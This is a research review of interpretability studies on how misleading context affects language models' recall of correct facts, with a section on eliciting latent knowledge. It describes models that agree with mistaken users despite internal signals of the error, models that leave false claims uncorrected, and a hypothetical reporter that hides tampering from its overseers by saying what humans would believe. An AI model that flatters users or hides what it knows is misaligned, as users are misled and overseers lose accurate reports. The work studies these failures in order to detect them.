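The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, because the label usually means that the article reports an event as not having happened, and that report can be true.

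Their toy model shows why tracking truth would help. Each training example names a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a model has learned the facts, but without using the first pair as a clue, it should expect the correct second attribute with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

where n is the number of possible attributes. If ρ is 0.8 and n is 100, that is about 80% in every case. A model that checks the first pair can instead be nearly certain after a true one and spread its bets after a false one. When n is large, this saves about 0.72 bits per prediction at ρ = 0.8, and the saving is greatest, at 1 bit, when ρ = 0.5.

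A small transformer trained on such examples memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and began to separate true from false after about 7,500. The model compares the attribute it has recalled for the first subject with the one in the text. If they match, their contributions partly cancel and leave a shorter vector in the residual stream. The network then rescales the vector to a standard length, which makes the next recalled fact stand out more. After a falsehood, the vector is longer before rescaling and the next fact stands out less, so this toy model still recalls the fact but with less confidence.

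Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, using sentences about the languages that people speak. The model assigned the correct answer about 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they added the average difference between true and false activations at layer 11, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even with the false sentences in the context. The answer had to come from the model, but because layer 11 is in the first half of the network, the model may have recalled it either before the change or only afterward.

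"Truth" in this work means agreement with what the training text usually says, which is close to plausibility. The theory explains why false statements might make a model rely less on its knowledge in general, but Gemma's readings reversed mainly on the topic of the conversation. If the theory were the whole explanation, Gemma's generic readings should have degraded more. Ravfogel and colleagues think large models are unlikely to use exactly the toy model's mechanism.

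### What the model represents while playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a different result from Lampinen and colleagues. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 figures and character types from the past, including Charles Darwin in 1882. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They built their truth probe from 1,600 plain true and false statements.

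A prompt describing a character was enough to make the model identify itself as that character every time, but the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs did not reach the range of true statements. For all 15 characters, these beliefs did score higher relative to other false statements. The gap between the two groups is more informative than the raw scores because the prompt also lowered the scores of true statements.

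Training the model on in-character answers had little more effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, it raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.05. When challenged, the model defended only 14% of those beliefs. Fine-tuning on harmful advice raised the scores of falsehoods such as the denial of historical atrocities by 0.28. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this result cannot show what a false passage does.

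Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues, in the Gemma experiments, read answers in the model's own turn. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's turn had no significant effect. A more likely reason is that their prompts described a character without asserting the false beliefs that the probe later tested. In the chakras conversation, the model had apparently spent several turns defending claims like those the probe tested. An experiment in which "Darwin" argues for the aether over several turns could test this explanation.

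The researchers also checked whether their probe was only detecting what the character would say. They trained another probe to separate the falsehoods that the character would believe from those it would reject. This probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). So the truth probe probably measures something other than what the character would say, although it may still respond to plausibility.

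When ordinary true and false statements were put into the chat format, the probe still separated them well at layer 56 of Llama but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, so the layer 56 results are more trustworthy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also reports that probes trained on plain statements can perform poorly in chat.

### Surprise at a false claim

A model may leave a false claim uncorrected because it is carrying out a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 requests containing false claims. One request was to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", though the car reached customers in 2012. The models corrected at least 80% of the claims when the request stood alone. The researchers then added routine details, such as a reason for the request, a format and an instruction not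 to add comments. They counted a correction as suppressed if the model went along with the claim in any of up to ten versions. By this measure, the added details suppressed from 19% of earlier corrections for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models retain the knowledge that the claim is false. They examined 134 cases in which Qwen3.5-9B had corrected a claim in the plain request but not in the longer one. At the words of the claim, the activations in the two versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Surprisal at those words, which is higher when the model gives them less probability, was also closely correlated between the two versions (r = 0.96).

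However, these measurements could hardly have come out differently, because a model of this kind processes each word using only the text before it. In the longer requests, the format and the instruction not to comment came after the claim, so they could not affect the activations at the claim. Only the opening background could, and in a separate test on six models, the background alone raised clear compliance by an average of 0.4 percentage points, while the instruction not to comment raised it by 10.1.

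Surprise is also a measure of plausibility, so a model can treat "2008" as unlikely in that sentence without recalling 2012. A high correlation does not show that the model's surprise stayed at the same level. The results suggest that the model processed the false claim normally when it first read it. Researchers would need to probe for the correct fact when the model begins to answer to find out whether the correction was available then.

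The researchers examined the last position before the answer, where the activations for the two versions separated most clearly in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model deciding whether to comply. But the two prompts end with different words, which alone could produce much of the separation.

Steering provides better evidence for their interpretation. Adding the average difference between the two versions raised Qwen's correction rate on these cases from 0% to 58%. In a separate comparison, the learned direction reached 50% and a random direction reached 10%. However, they also counted refusals and statements that the claim could not be verified as corrections, so a model could pass without recalling the true date. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater caution.

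Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, probed Llama 3 8B at the last position before the answer. Their probe distinguished passages that contradicted the model's stored answers from passages that supported them, with about 90% accuracy around layer 14. The signal was absent in the earliest layers. A probe that predicted which answer the model would give was most accurate at layer 16.

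If the model registers a contradiction, it must have compared the passage with something it had learned, which would be evidence that the passage doesn't completely block recall. But the main dataset makes its false passages by swapping one name for another, which can produce odd wording, and the probe may have detected that instead of the contradiction. Even a probe that does detect the contradiction doesn't identify the correct answer.

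### Whether context pushes the truth aside

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, claim that misleading context displaces the correct answer sideways and leaves it intact. They tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on exam questions, and kept the cases where a model answered correctly at first but then switched to the planted answer. To measure the shift that the false claim caused in each case, they subtracted the residual stream without the claim from the stream with it.

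Zhang and Lin compared this shift with the output vector of the correct answer, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for that answer. The average cosines were between −0.06 and −0.15, so the two were nearly perpendicular. The length of the stream changed by only a few per cent, but the score of the correct answer still fell sharply, mostly in the last fifth of the layers. They conclude that the context rotates the activations away from the truth without erasing it.

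The numbers do not support that conclusion. Apart from a constant scaling, the score of an answer is

score = (x · w) / |x|

where x is the residual stream and w is the answer's output vector. If the shift were exactly perpendicular to w, it would leave x · w unchanged. As long as the length |x| also stayed the same, the score would not fall at all. The collapse must therefore come mainly from the small part of the shift that points against the correct answer.

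A small cosine can have a large effect because the vectors are long. Suppose the stream x has a length of 100, w has a length of 1, and the cosine between them is 0.1. The correct answer's score, x · w, is then 10. A shift of length 100 with a cosine of −0.1 contributes −10, which cancels that score, and the stream can still end up the same length as before. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even −0.06 indicates a systematic push against the correct answer.

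The direction w, which Zhang and Lin call the truth direction, represents only the model's readiness to output one particular answer. They found that this readiness falls when the model follows the false claim, as it would whether the cause is override, blocked recall or overwriting.

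## What changes when a model's internal activity is altered

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. To learn which information affects the model's answer, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Several teams have done this with misleading context and drawn different conclusions about what happens to the correct answer.

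### Noticing an error and agreeing anyway

The override account goes back at least to *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models classification tasks preceded by wrongly labelled examples. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), the middle layers computed the correct label, and attention in the late layers then copied the wrong label from the examples. These tasks mostly require the model to classify text in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that it can recall a fact from its weights and then override it.

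In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in sycophancy. They put a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B" before exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with around 7 billion parameters chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, though this figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor.

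To see when the user's option took over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and scored each option at each layer:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

A logit is the model's score for a token before the model converts scores into probabilities. Without the remark, the correct option's logit pulled ahead at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. With the remark, the logit for the user's option pulled ahead in those layers instead, and the correct option never gained a strong lead.

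Despite the paper's title, these curves look more like blocked recall than an override, in which the correct option should lead at first and then fall behind. But the logit lens cannot rule out an override, because it would miss a correct answer that the model had recalled but not yet turned into a choice of letter.

Pandey makes a more direct case for override. Each attention layer has many attention heads, small units that each move their own kind of information between positions in the text. Pandey compared how the heads respond to errors in two situations. In one, a user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?". In the other, the model judges whether a plain statement is true or false. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers.

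In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same heads tended to rank highly in both situations, with a median overlap of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Switching off those 13 heads raised the rate at which Gemma agreed with a mistaken user from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that a claim is wrong, and that a sycophantic model registers the error and agrees anyway.

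The ablation supports only part of this. It shows that Gemma needs these heads to resist a mistaken user, which it did 72% of the time with the heads on. The claim that an error signal was overridden is about the other 28% of cases, and switching the heads off cannot show whether they were signalling an error in those cases.

The stable accuracy is also limited evidence. Pandey chose the heads partly because they respond to false statements, yet Gemma judged statements just as well without them, so the judgement must reach the output by another route. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50% with the heads off, but guessing also gives 50% on a true/false test, so this result cannot show that any knowledge survived.

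Qwen3-8B provides better evidence of another kind. In one of Pandey's tests, it agreed with the mistaken user every time. Yet a probe trained to detect whether the user was wrong also separated plain true and false statements, with an AUROC of 0.85 (0.5 is chance). Qwen's activations therefore distinguished wrong claims from right ones even though its answers did not. The probe may be responding to plausibility rather than truth, but this is what we would expect if a model detected an error and agreed anyway.

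However, the heads do not work the same way in every model. Switching them off in Qwen3-8B lowered agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the 57 shared heads with its average made no clear difference, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in large models. Pandey reports that removing the residual-stream direction that separates mistaken users from correct ones still raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B.

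Pandey also used the logit lens to compare cases where a model agreed with the mistaken user and cases where it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups peaked before the last layer and then shrank, which Pandey interprets as later layers overriding a correct judgement. But this gap cannot show that the model ever favoured the correct answer in the cases where it agreed with the user. Showing that would require tracking those cases separately. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap kept growing until the last layer, so even this indirect sign of an override was missing.

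### Training changes the behaviour more than the signal

If sycophantic models already detect the user's errors, training could make them less sycophantic without changing how well they detect errors. Pandey tested this by comparing Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base weights but with updated later stages of training. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only slightly, from 57 to 51.

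Removing the direction for a mistaken user raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. Pandey takes this to mean that the signal had become easier to reach. Part of the difference between the models arises because agreement could rise by at most 61 points in the older model and 96.5 in the newer one. As a share of the maximum possible rise, the effect still grew from about 17% to 28%.

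Meta may have changed many things at once, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. In half of the 1,000 training pairs, the user was right, so the models could not succeed by always disagreeing. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

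After the anti-sycophancy training, the probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences changed it by no more than 0.002, so the small declines probably came from the anti-sycophancy training. Training that makes a model more sycophantic can also leave the heads unchanged. Zephyr-7B, a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, but the rankings of its heads in the two situations matched as closely as they did in Mistral-7B.

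These comparisons are Pandey's best evidence for override, because the information that a claim was false seems to have been present in the models before and after they learned to act on it. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, whose probe was not very accurate to begin with.

### When several models support the same wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo studied a stronger form of pressure and reached a different conclusion. They used 400 humanities questions for which Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct option a probability above 0.8 when each question was asked alone. After each question, they quoted three other models' arguments for the same wrong option and added that all three agreed.

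Llama counted as yielding when its activations at layer 25 were closer to the usual pattern for the planted option than to the pattern for the correct one. By this measure, it yielded on 75.75% of questions when the arguments appeared in the user's message, and on 97.75% when the same text appeared as the model's own earlier replies. The first figure is probably too low, because some of the quoted arguments supported the correct answer by mistake. Without those questions, it was 85%. With a single insistent user, Llama yielded on only 44%.

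A frozen probe for the correct option, applied at the last layer, scored 18.75% when the arguments were in the user's message and 1.50% when they were in the model's own replies. Chance is 25%. As with the inverted readings in Gemma, scores below chance don't by themselves show that the wrong answer has replaced the right one, because the probe at the last layer may be detecting the letter the model is about to output.

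Training on human feedback, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, is not the main source of the susceptibility. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared trained models from four families with their base versions, which had learned only to predict text. On questions that both versions knew, the base model yielded at least as often as the trained one in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the arguments appeared as the model's own replies, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B yielded in 92% of cases and the trained version in 38%. This is compatible with Pandey's finding that many of the shared heads were already present in a base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

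Llama was much less likely to adopt the wrong option when one of its three peers supported the right one. The table gives the share of questions on which it adopted the wrong option in that case and when all three peers supported the wrong option.

| Where the arguments appeared | Three wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% |
| The model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 24.50% |
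| The result of a software tool | 97.75% | 44.25% |

The dissenter didn't need a good argument. One that merely disagreed and named the correct option had 80 to 90% of the full effect.

The dissenter also puts the correct answer into the prompt, so Llama could have copied it without recalling anything. But if Llama had simply chosen the most common answer in the prompt, it would have followed the majority. Something else must have led it to the dissenter's answer, most likely its own knowledge. Similarly, people can often recognize an answer that they could not recall unaided.

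A dissenter who gives a different wrong answer would make a better test. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and two peers say Sydney and one says Perth. If the model then answers Canberra, which nobody in the prompt has named, the disagreement must have weakened the pressure enough for the model to use its own knowledge.

### What a patch from a clean run can prove

Wang and colleagues, like Kumarappan and Mujoo, repaired misled runs by patching in activations from runs without the falsehood. Wang and colleagues patched Llama 3.1 8B at layer 32 and cut its agreement with the user by 36%. The reverse patch, from a misled run into a clean one, raised agreement to 47%. They conclude that late activations cause sycophancy. But layer 32 is the model's last, where the state at the final position almost directly determines the answer. Copying that state would replace one answer with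 another whether the falsehood had overridden, blocked or overwritten the correct one.

Patches at earlier layers have the same problem if the clean run's answer is already fixed by then, but a series of them can still show at which layers the falsehood takes effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the state at the last position one layer at a time. The arguments had lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764 on average. Patching at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of this, layer 14 recovered 0.289 and layer 16 recovered 0.668. From layer 18 onwards, a patch recovered about 97% of the loss. Within this window, almost all of the effect came from attention, and the MLPs contributed nothing measurable.

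This is evidence against a late override in this task. The false arguments are still in the prompt after the patch, so if layers 19 to 32 normally used those arguments to replace a correct answer, they should have replaced the patched one too. Instead, they barely changed it. However, the misled state itself may carry something that causes a later override, and the patch would have removed it.

The window that Kumarappan and Mujoo report nearly coincides with the late shift that Wang and colleagues found, although they contrast the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams studied, the options separated at around layers 16 to 19 in one study, and patches began to work between layers 14 and 18 in the other. These layers are probably where the chosen letter, right or wrong, reaches the last position.

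Steering is a better test of whether a misled state still holds the correct answer, because it adds no information specific to the question. Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted four times the average difference between misled and clean activations at layer 25. The planted answer's probability fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the correct answer's rose by only 10.5.

If the correct answer had been the second most probable, it should have gained more. When only the planted answer's logit falls, the other options gain in proportion to the probability they already have. Suppose a model gives Sydney, the planted answer, 80%, Canberra 14%, and Melbourne and Perth 3% each. Canberra has 70% of the probability not assigned to Sydney, so if Sydney loses 32.5 percentage points, Canberra should gain almost 23. An equal split among the three other options would give each 10.8 points, which is very close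 to what the correct answer gained.

A second intervention gave a similar result. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a large set of more interpretable features. On 50 questions, they reset the 100 features the pressure had changed most to their average values in clean runs. The planted answer lost 21.9 points and the correct one gained 3.5, less than it would have gained if the lost points had been split equally among the other answers. Almost all the effect came from resetting features the pressure had weakened, many of which respond to humanities content. Resetting the features it had strengthened did little.

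Both results count against a simple override, in which the correct answer remains present but hidden by the planted one until the last layer. They are not decisive, because the averages combine questions where Llama adopted the planted answer with questions where it didn't. Subtracting four times the average difference is also a large change that may have damaged the correct answer along with the planted one. Applying the same subtraction to questions without false arguments would show how much damage it does.

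### Cutting a subject off from the falsehood

Recovering a correct answer is more informative when the experimenter only blocks a path inside the model and adds nothing. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, blocked paths in models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement about a famous person, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name or picture and then a question about the subject. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and answer correctly without the false statement.

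Models followed the false statement more often when given a name than when given a picture. When asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the remembered artist in 4% of cases when given the artwork's name and 52% when given a picture of it. The gap ranged from large to absent depending on the kind of question, and the largest Gemma model tested showed almost no gap.

Earlier research had found that MLPs at the positions of a subject's name retrieve facts about it, which attention then carries to the position where the model answers. Paraselli and colleagues suspected that the false statement was disrupting this retrieval. They therefore stopped the subject's positions from attending to the false statement, while letting the last position read it as usual. They tracked the balance between the two answers:

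margin = log P(remembered answer) − log P(planted answer)

With names, the blocking shifted the margin strongly towards the remembered answer. The researchers then repeated the blocking but held the MLP outputs at the subject's positions to their values from the ordinary misled run, and most of the shift disappeared. So the blocking had worked mainly by changing those MLPs' outputs, as expected if the false statement had been suppressing retrieval.

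When the subject was shown in a picture, blocking attention had little effect. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the models need more layers to identify a pictured subject, so the false statement cannot suppress retrieval in time.

This is the most direct evidence that misleading context can block recall. The remembered answer became more likely relative to the planted one, even though no clean run supplied it and the position that produced the answer could still access the false statement. However, the margin between the two answers also rises if the planted answer merely becomes less likely, and some information about that answer may pass through the subject's positions. A larger margin also doesn't mean that the false statement had blocked recall completely.

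### Attention heads that serve memory and context

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can carry both remembered facts and information from the prompt, which makes override harder to study. Earlier researchers had proposed that separate "memory heads" and "context heads" did this.

In one experiment, researchers switched off attention heads in Gemma-2b after giving it a false claim about a country's capital, either in a single sentence or in a persuasive paragraph. Two of the four heads that most influenced the planted answer after the sentence had the opposite influence after the paragraph. Switching off one of them raised the planted answer's probability by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. A head's effect evidently depends on what earlier layers have passed to it.

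The effects of switching off heads also don't add up. After the paragraph, the correct answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. This is a reason for caution about ablations like Pandey's, because switching off a group of heads can also change what the remaining heads do.

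Li and colleagues show with a small theoretical model how one head could come to serve both sources. The head can look at the subject of a fact and produce the stored answer, or look at an earlier statement and copy the answer given there. The planted answer wins if

exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the statement and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it then promotes each answer. If C₃ and C₄ are equal and C₁ exceeds C₂ by 1, the planted answer gets about 2.7 times as much support as the other answer. In this simplest form of override, both answers reach the output and the model gives the one with more support. The theory proves that this can happen in a two-layer network with idealised inputs, but larger models may work differently.

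The team's practical method is more informative about real models. It runs a misleading prompt once and saves the output of a few chosen attention heads. It then runs the prompt again, adding scaled copies of those outputs, positive for some heads and negative for others. After a persuasive false paragraph, Gemma-2b answered correctly only 0.2% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact. The method raised this to 73.4%, close to the model's 78.1% without the false paragraph. It raised Llama 2 7B from 0.2% to 83.0%, slightly above its normal score of 82.5%. Telling the models to rely on their own memory raised their scores to only 10.5% and 19.8%, respectively.

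The correct answers must have come from the models themselves, because everything the method added came from the misled run. The researchers used known answers to choose the heads, but they used only four examples, all about capitals. The same heads also worked on facts about authors, athletes and companies.

This rules out the idea that a persuasive falsehood makes the correct answer unrecoverable for the whole run, but it doesn't show that the answer was present all along. Strengthening a head that already carried the correct answer would show that the answer had been present but overridden, whereas weakening a head that interfered with retrieval could let the model recall the answer for the first time. The method does both at once, so its success fits either explanation. Testing the two kinds of scaling separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

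### Statements that a later sentence corrects

What a falsehood can change depends on whether it comes before or after the words that prompt a model to recall a fact. Ding (2026) shows why in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, using sentences that briefly mislead the reader, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first thinks the man hunted the deer, then has to give up this reading at "ran".

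A language model computes its activations for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and does not revise them afterward. Ding found in 24 models that the abandoned reading still influenced how the model continued later sentences. Replacing the activations at "the deer" with ones computed under the correct reading removed nearly all of this influence in the two largest models Ding patched (32 and 70 billion parameters).

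Ding then tested statements followed by a correction, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model had to complete "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence said that a dinner was on Thursday, so the word still appeared in the prompt but was not a mistake about the meeting. In eight of nine models, the corrected statement made the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" about 2 to 10 times higher than in the control. The correction therefore had not cancelled the earlier statement, although the models did not necessarily answer "Thursday".

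The old value, "Thursday", reached the answer by different routes in different models. In six models, stopping the answer's position from reading the first sentence made no difference. The old value's influence disappeared only when no later position could read the first sentence, so it had reached the answer through the intervening words, including the correction itself. In the other three models, at least part of the influence came directly from the first sentence.

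Both days come from the prompt, so this is not a conflict with stored knowledge. But it helps explain Shnaidman's finding that deleting a user's false claims restored normal behaviour much more reliably than having the user retract them.

The same property of transformers can protect correct information. In the standard prompt that Kumarappan and Mujoo used, the question and its options came before the peers' arguments, so the arguments cannot change the activations at those earlier positions. If the model recalls anything about the answer while it processes the question, later text can neither block nor overwrite that recall. The arguments can still affect whether the information reaches the last position.

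### How far the findings conflict

Pandey disagrees with Kumarappan and Mujoo largely because their studies test models for different things. Pandey's user asks "Am I correct?", and a model can answer no without knowing the right answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo looked for the correct one of four options. A model given the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital may register an error even if its activations at the last position don't contain Canberra. Both studies could then be right about the same prompt.

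The layer at which the planted answer takes the lead also depends on the kind of pressure. On humanities questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that this happened in Llama at layer 17 with three peers, but only at around layer 27 with a single insistent user, which is closer to Pandey's set-up. On questions that involve calculation, the change came at layer 16 even with a single user, and Llama gave the planted answer more often, in 65.5% of cases. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a model can easily check a false claim against a stored fact, but not against an answer that takes several steps to work out. A late override may therefore be more common when one person contradicts a fact that the model has learned well.

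The models also differ too much to generalize from any one of them. Gemma-2-9B yielded to a single user in 51% of cases and to three peers in 15%, the reverse of Llama's pattern. Qwen2.5-7B yielded to each about 8% of the time.

The results on the correct answer are easier to reconcile than the papers' conclusions. Kumarappan and Mujoo intervened late and did not bring out any particular answer. Paraselli and colleagues intervened early, at the subject's own positions, and shifted the balance towards the remembered answer. We would expect both results if misleading context blocks recall. Overwriting could also explain why the late intervention failed, but it does not as easily explain the role of the MLPs at the subject's positions. However, the experiments used different models, tasks and prompt orders. Paraselli and colleagues put the falsehood before the subject, where it could interfere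 with retrieval from the start.

A single experiment could separate these factors. Researchers could ask Llama 3.1 8B the same questions about capitals with the sentence about Sydney either before or after the question, and leave Sydney out of the options. In each order, they could block attention to the false sentence from either the positions for "Australia" or the last position. If the falsehood blocks recall, blocking attention from "Australia" should help only when the sentence comes first. If the model recalls Canberra and then overrides it, blocking attention from the last position should restore the answer "Canberra" in either order.

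## Consequences for eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report something it has worked out but does not show in its ordinary output.

### The vault and its two reporters

An imaginary vault that protects a diamond illustrates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. One part, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system chooses actions that lead to footage they approve of. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must have detected the tampering in the proposed actions.

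Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator expresses the predictor's conclusions in human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, but when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

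Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a formal version of this. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most probable given what it has observed. If an evaluator rewards a model only for its answers, and the training does not favour one fully capable model over another, the result may be a model that predicts the evaluator's verdicts, even if every verdict during training was correct. This can happen whenever the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data.

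The theorem does not rule out training that favours honest reporters in some other way, such as by using the model's activations, but such a preference is hard to specify. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to describe from those that fit the footage.

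### What a misled model leaves for a reporter

The predictor in the vault example needs information about the tampering to predict the footage, but a model that has read a false passage about Australia can answer "Sydney" by copying the passage, without recalling Canberra. So whether there is latent knowledge to elicit in that run depends on whether the passage only hid the correct answer or kept the model from recalling it.

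A human simulator would answer "Sydney" in every case if it imitates a person who knows only what is in the passage. A direct translator could report "Canberra" under override if it can tell the recalled answer from the planted one, and under overwriting if it reads a layer before the replacement. Under blocked recall, it could report only the planted answer, which would be honest but wrong. Training the reporter further would not help. Researchers would first have to restore the recall, for instance by cutting the word "Australia" off from the false statement, as Paraselli and colleagues did with other subjects.

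Friedl and colleagues assume that a model always makes the best use of what it has learned. Under this assumption, they prove that a sufficiently capable and well-informed model is truthful whenever it is honest. Their framework therefore leaves out blocked recall, such as when a model has the answer "Canberra" in its weights but cannot recall it.

### Searching for truth without labels

People cannot label the cases for which they most want a reporter. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations that is logically consistent in the way truth should be, for example by assigning opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

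The researchers take a yes/no question and give the model two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

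[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would minimise it, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 if the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", and 0.25 if it assigns 0.5 to both.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This looks like override, in which the context changes a model's answer but leaves its knowledge intact. However, the prefix gave wrong answers only to other questions, not to the one being asked.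 Many of the tasks also required little recall from the weights, because they were about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive.

The loss also cannot distinguish truth from a consistent falsehood. For the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", a truthful probe gives "Yes" 0 and "No" 1, while a probe that follows the false passage gives the reverse, and both have a loss of zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups. Even a probe that separates true answers from false ones may mark the true ones as false. Burns and colleagues handled this by scoring the probe both ways and reporting the higher accuracy, which requires labels.

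The property the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and a planted answer can be very prominent. Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" to film reviews, choosing Alice's opinion at random and describing her as an expert whom everyone copies. Contrast-consistent search then found Alice's opinion and mostly missed whether the review was positive. A plot of activations from Chinchilla, the model they used, showed that positive and negative reviews were still separated, but less strongly. The activations therefore still contained the correct answer, but nothing in the method favored it over Alice's opinion.

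### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made models whose answers can differ from what they know, depending on a name in the prompt. They trained 96 models, each on one of 12 tasks, to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. In one task, Bob judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether its longitude is greater than zero.

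The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the possible improvement each probe achieved:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, it scored 0.79, which was about 75% of the way from a floor of 0.53 to a ceiling of 0.87. At the time, these results were encouraging because they suggested that people could train a probe on cases where they trusted the model and then use it on cases where they didn't.

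These models are close to a pure case of override, because the researchers trained them to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. Bob's prompts contain no argument for the mistake and nothing that could disrupt recall. Many of the tasks, such as addition, involve no stored facts. The hemisphere task does involve them, and the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on its hard questions. The task about capital cities reveals little, because the models barely learned Bob's mistake, so there was almost no gap to recover.

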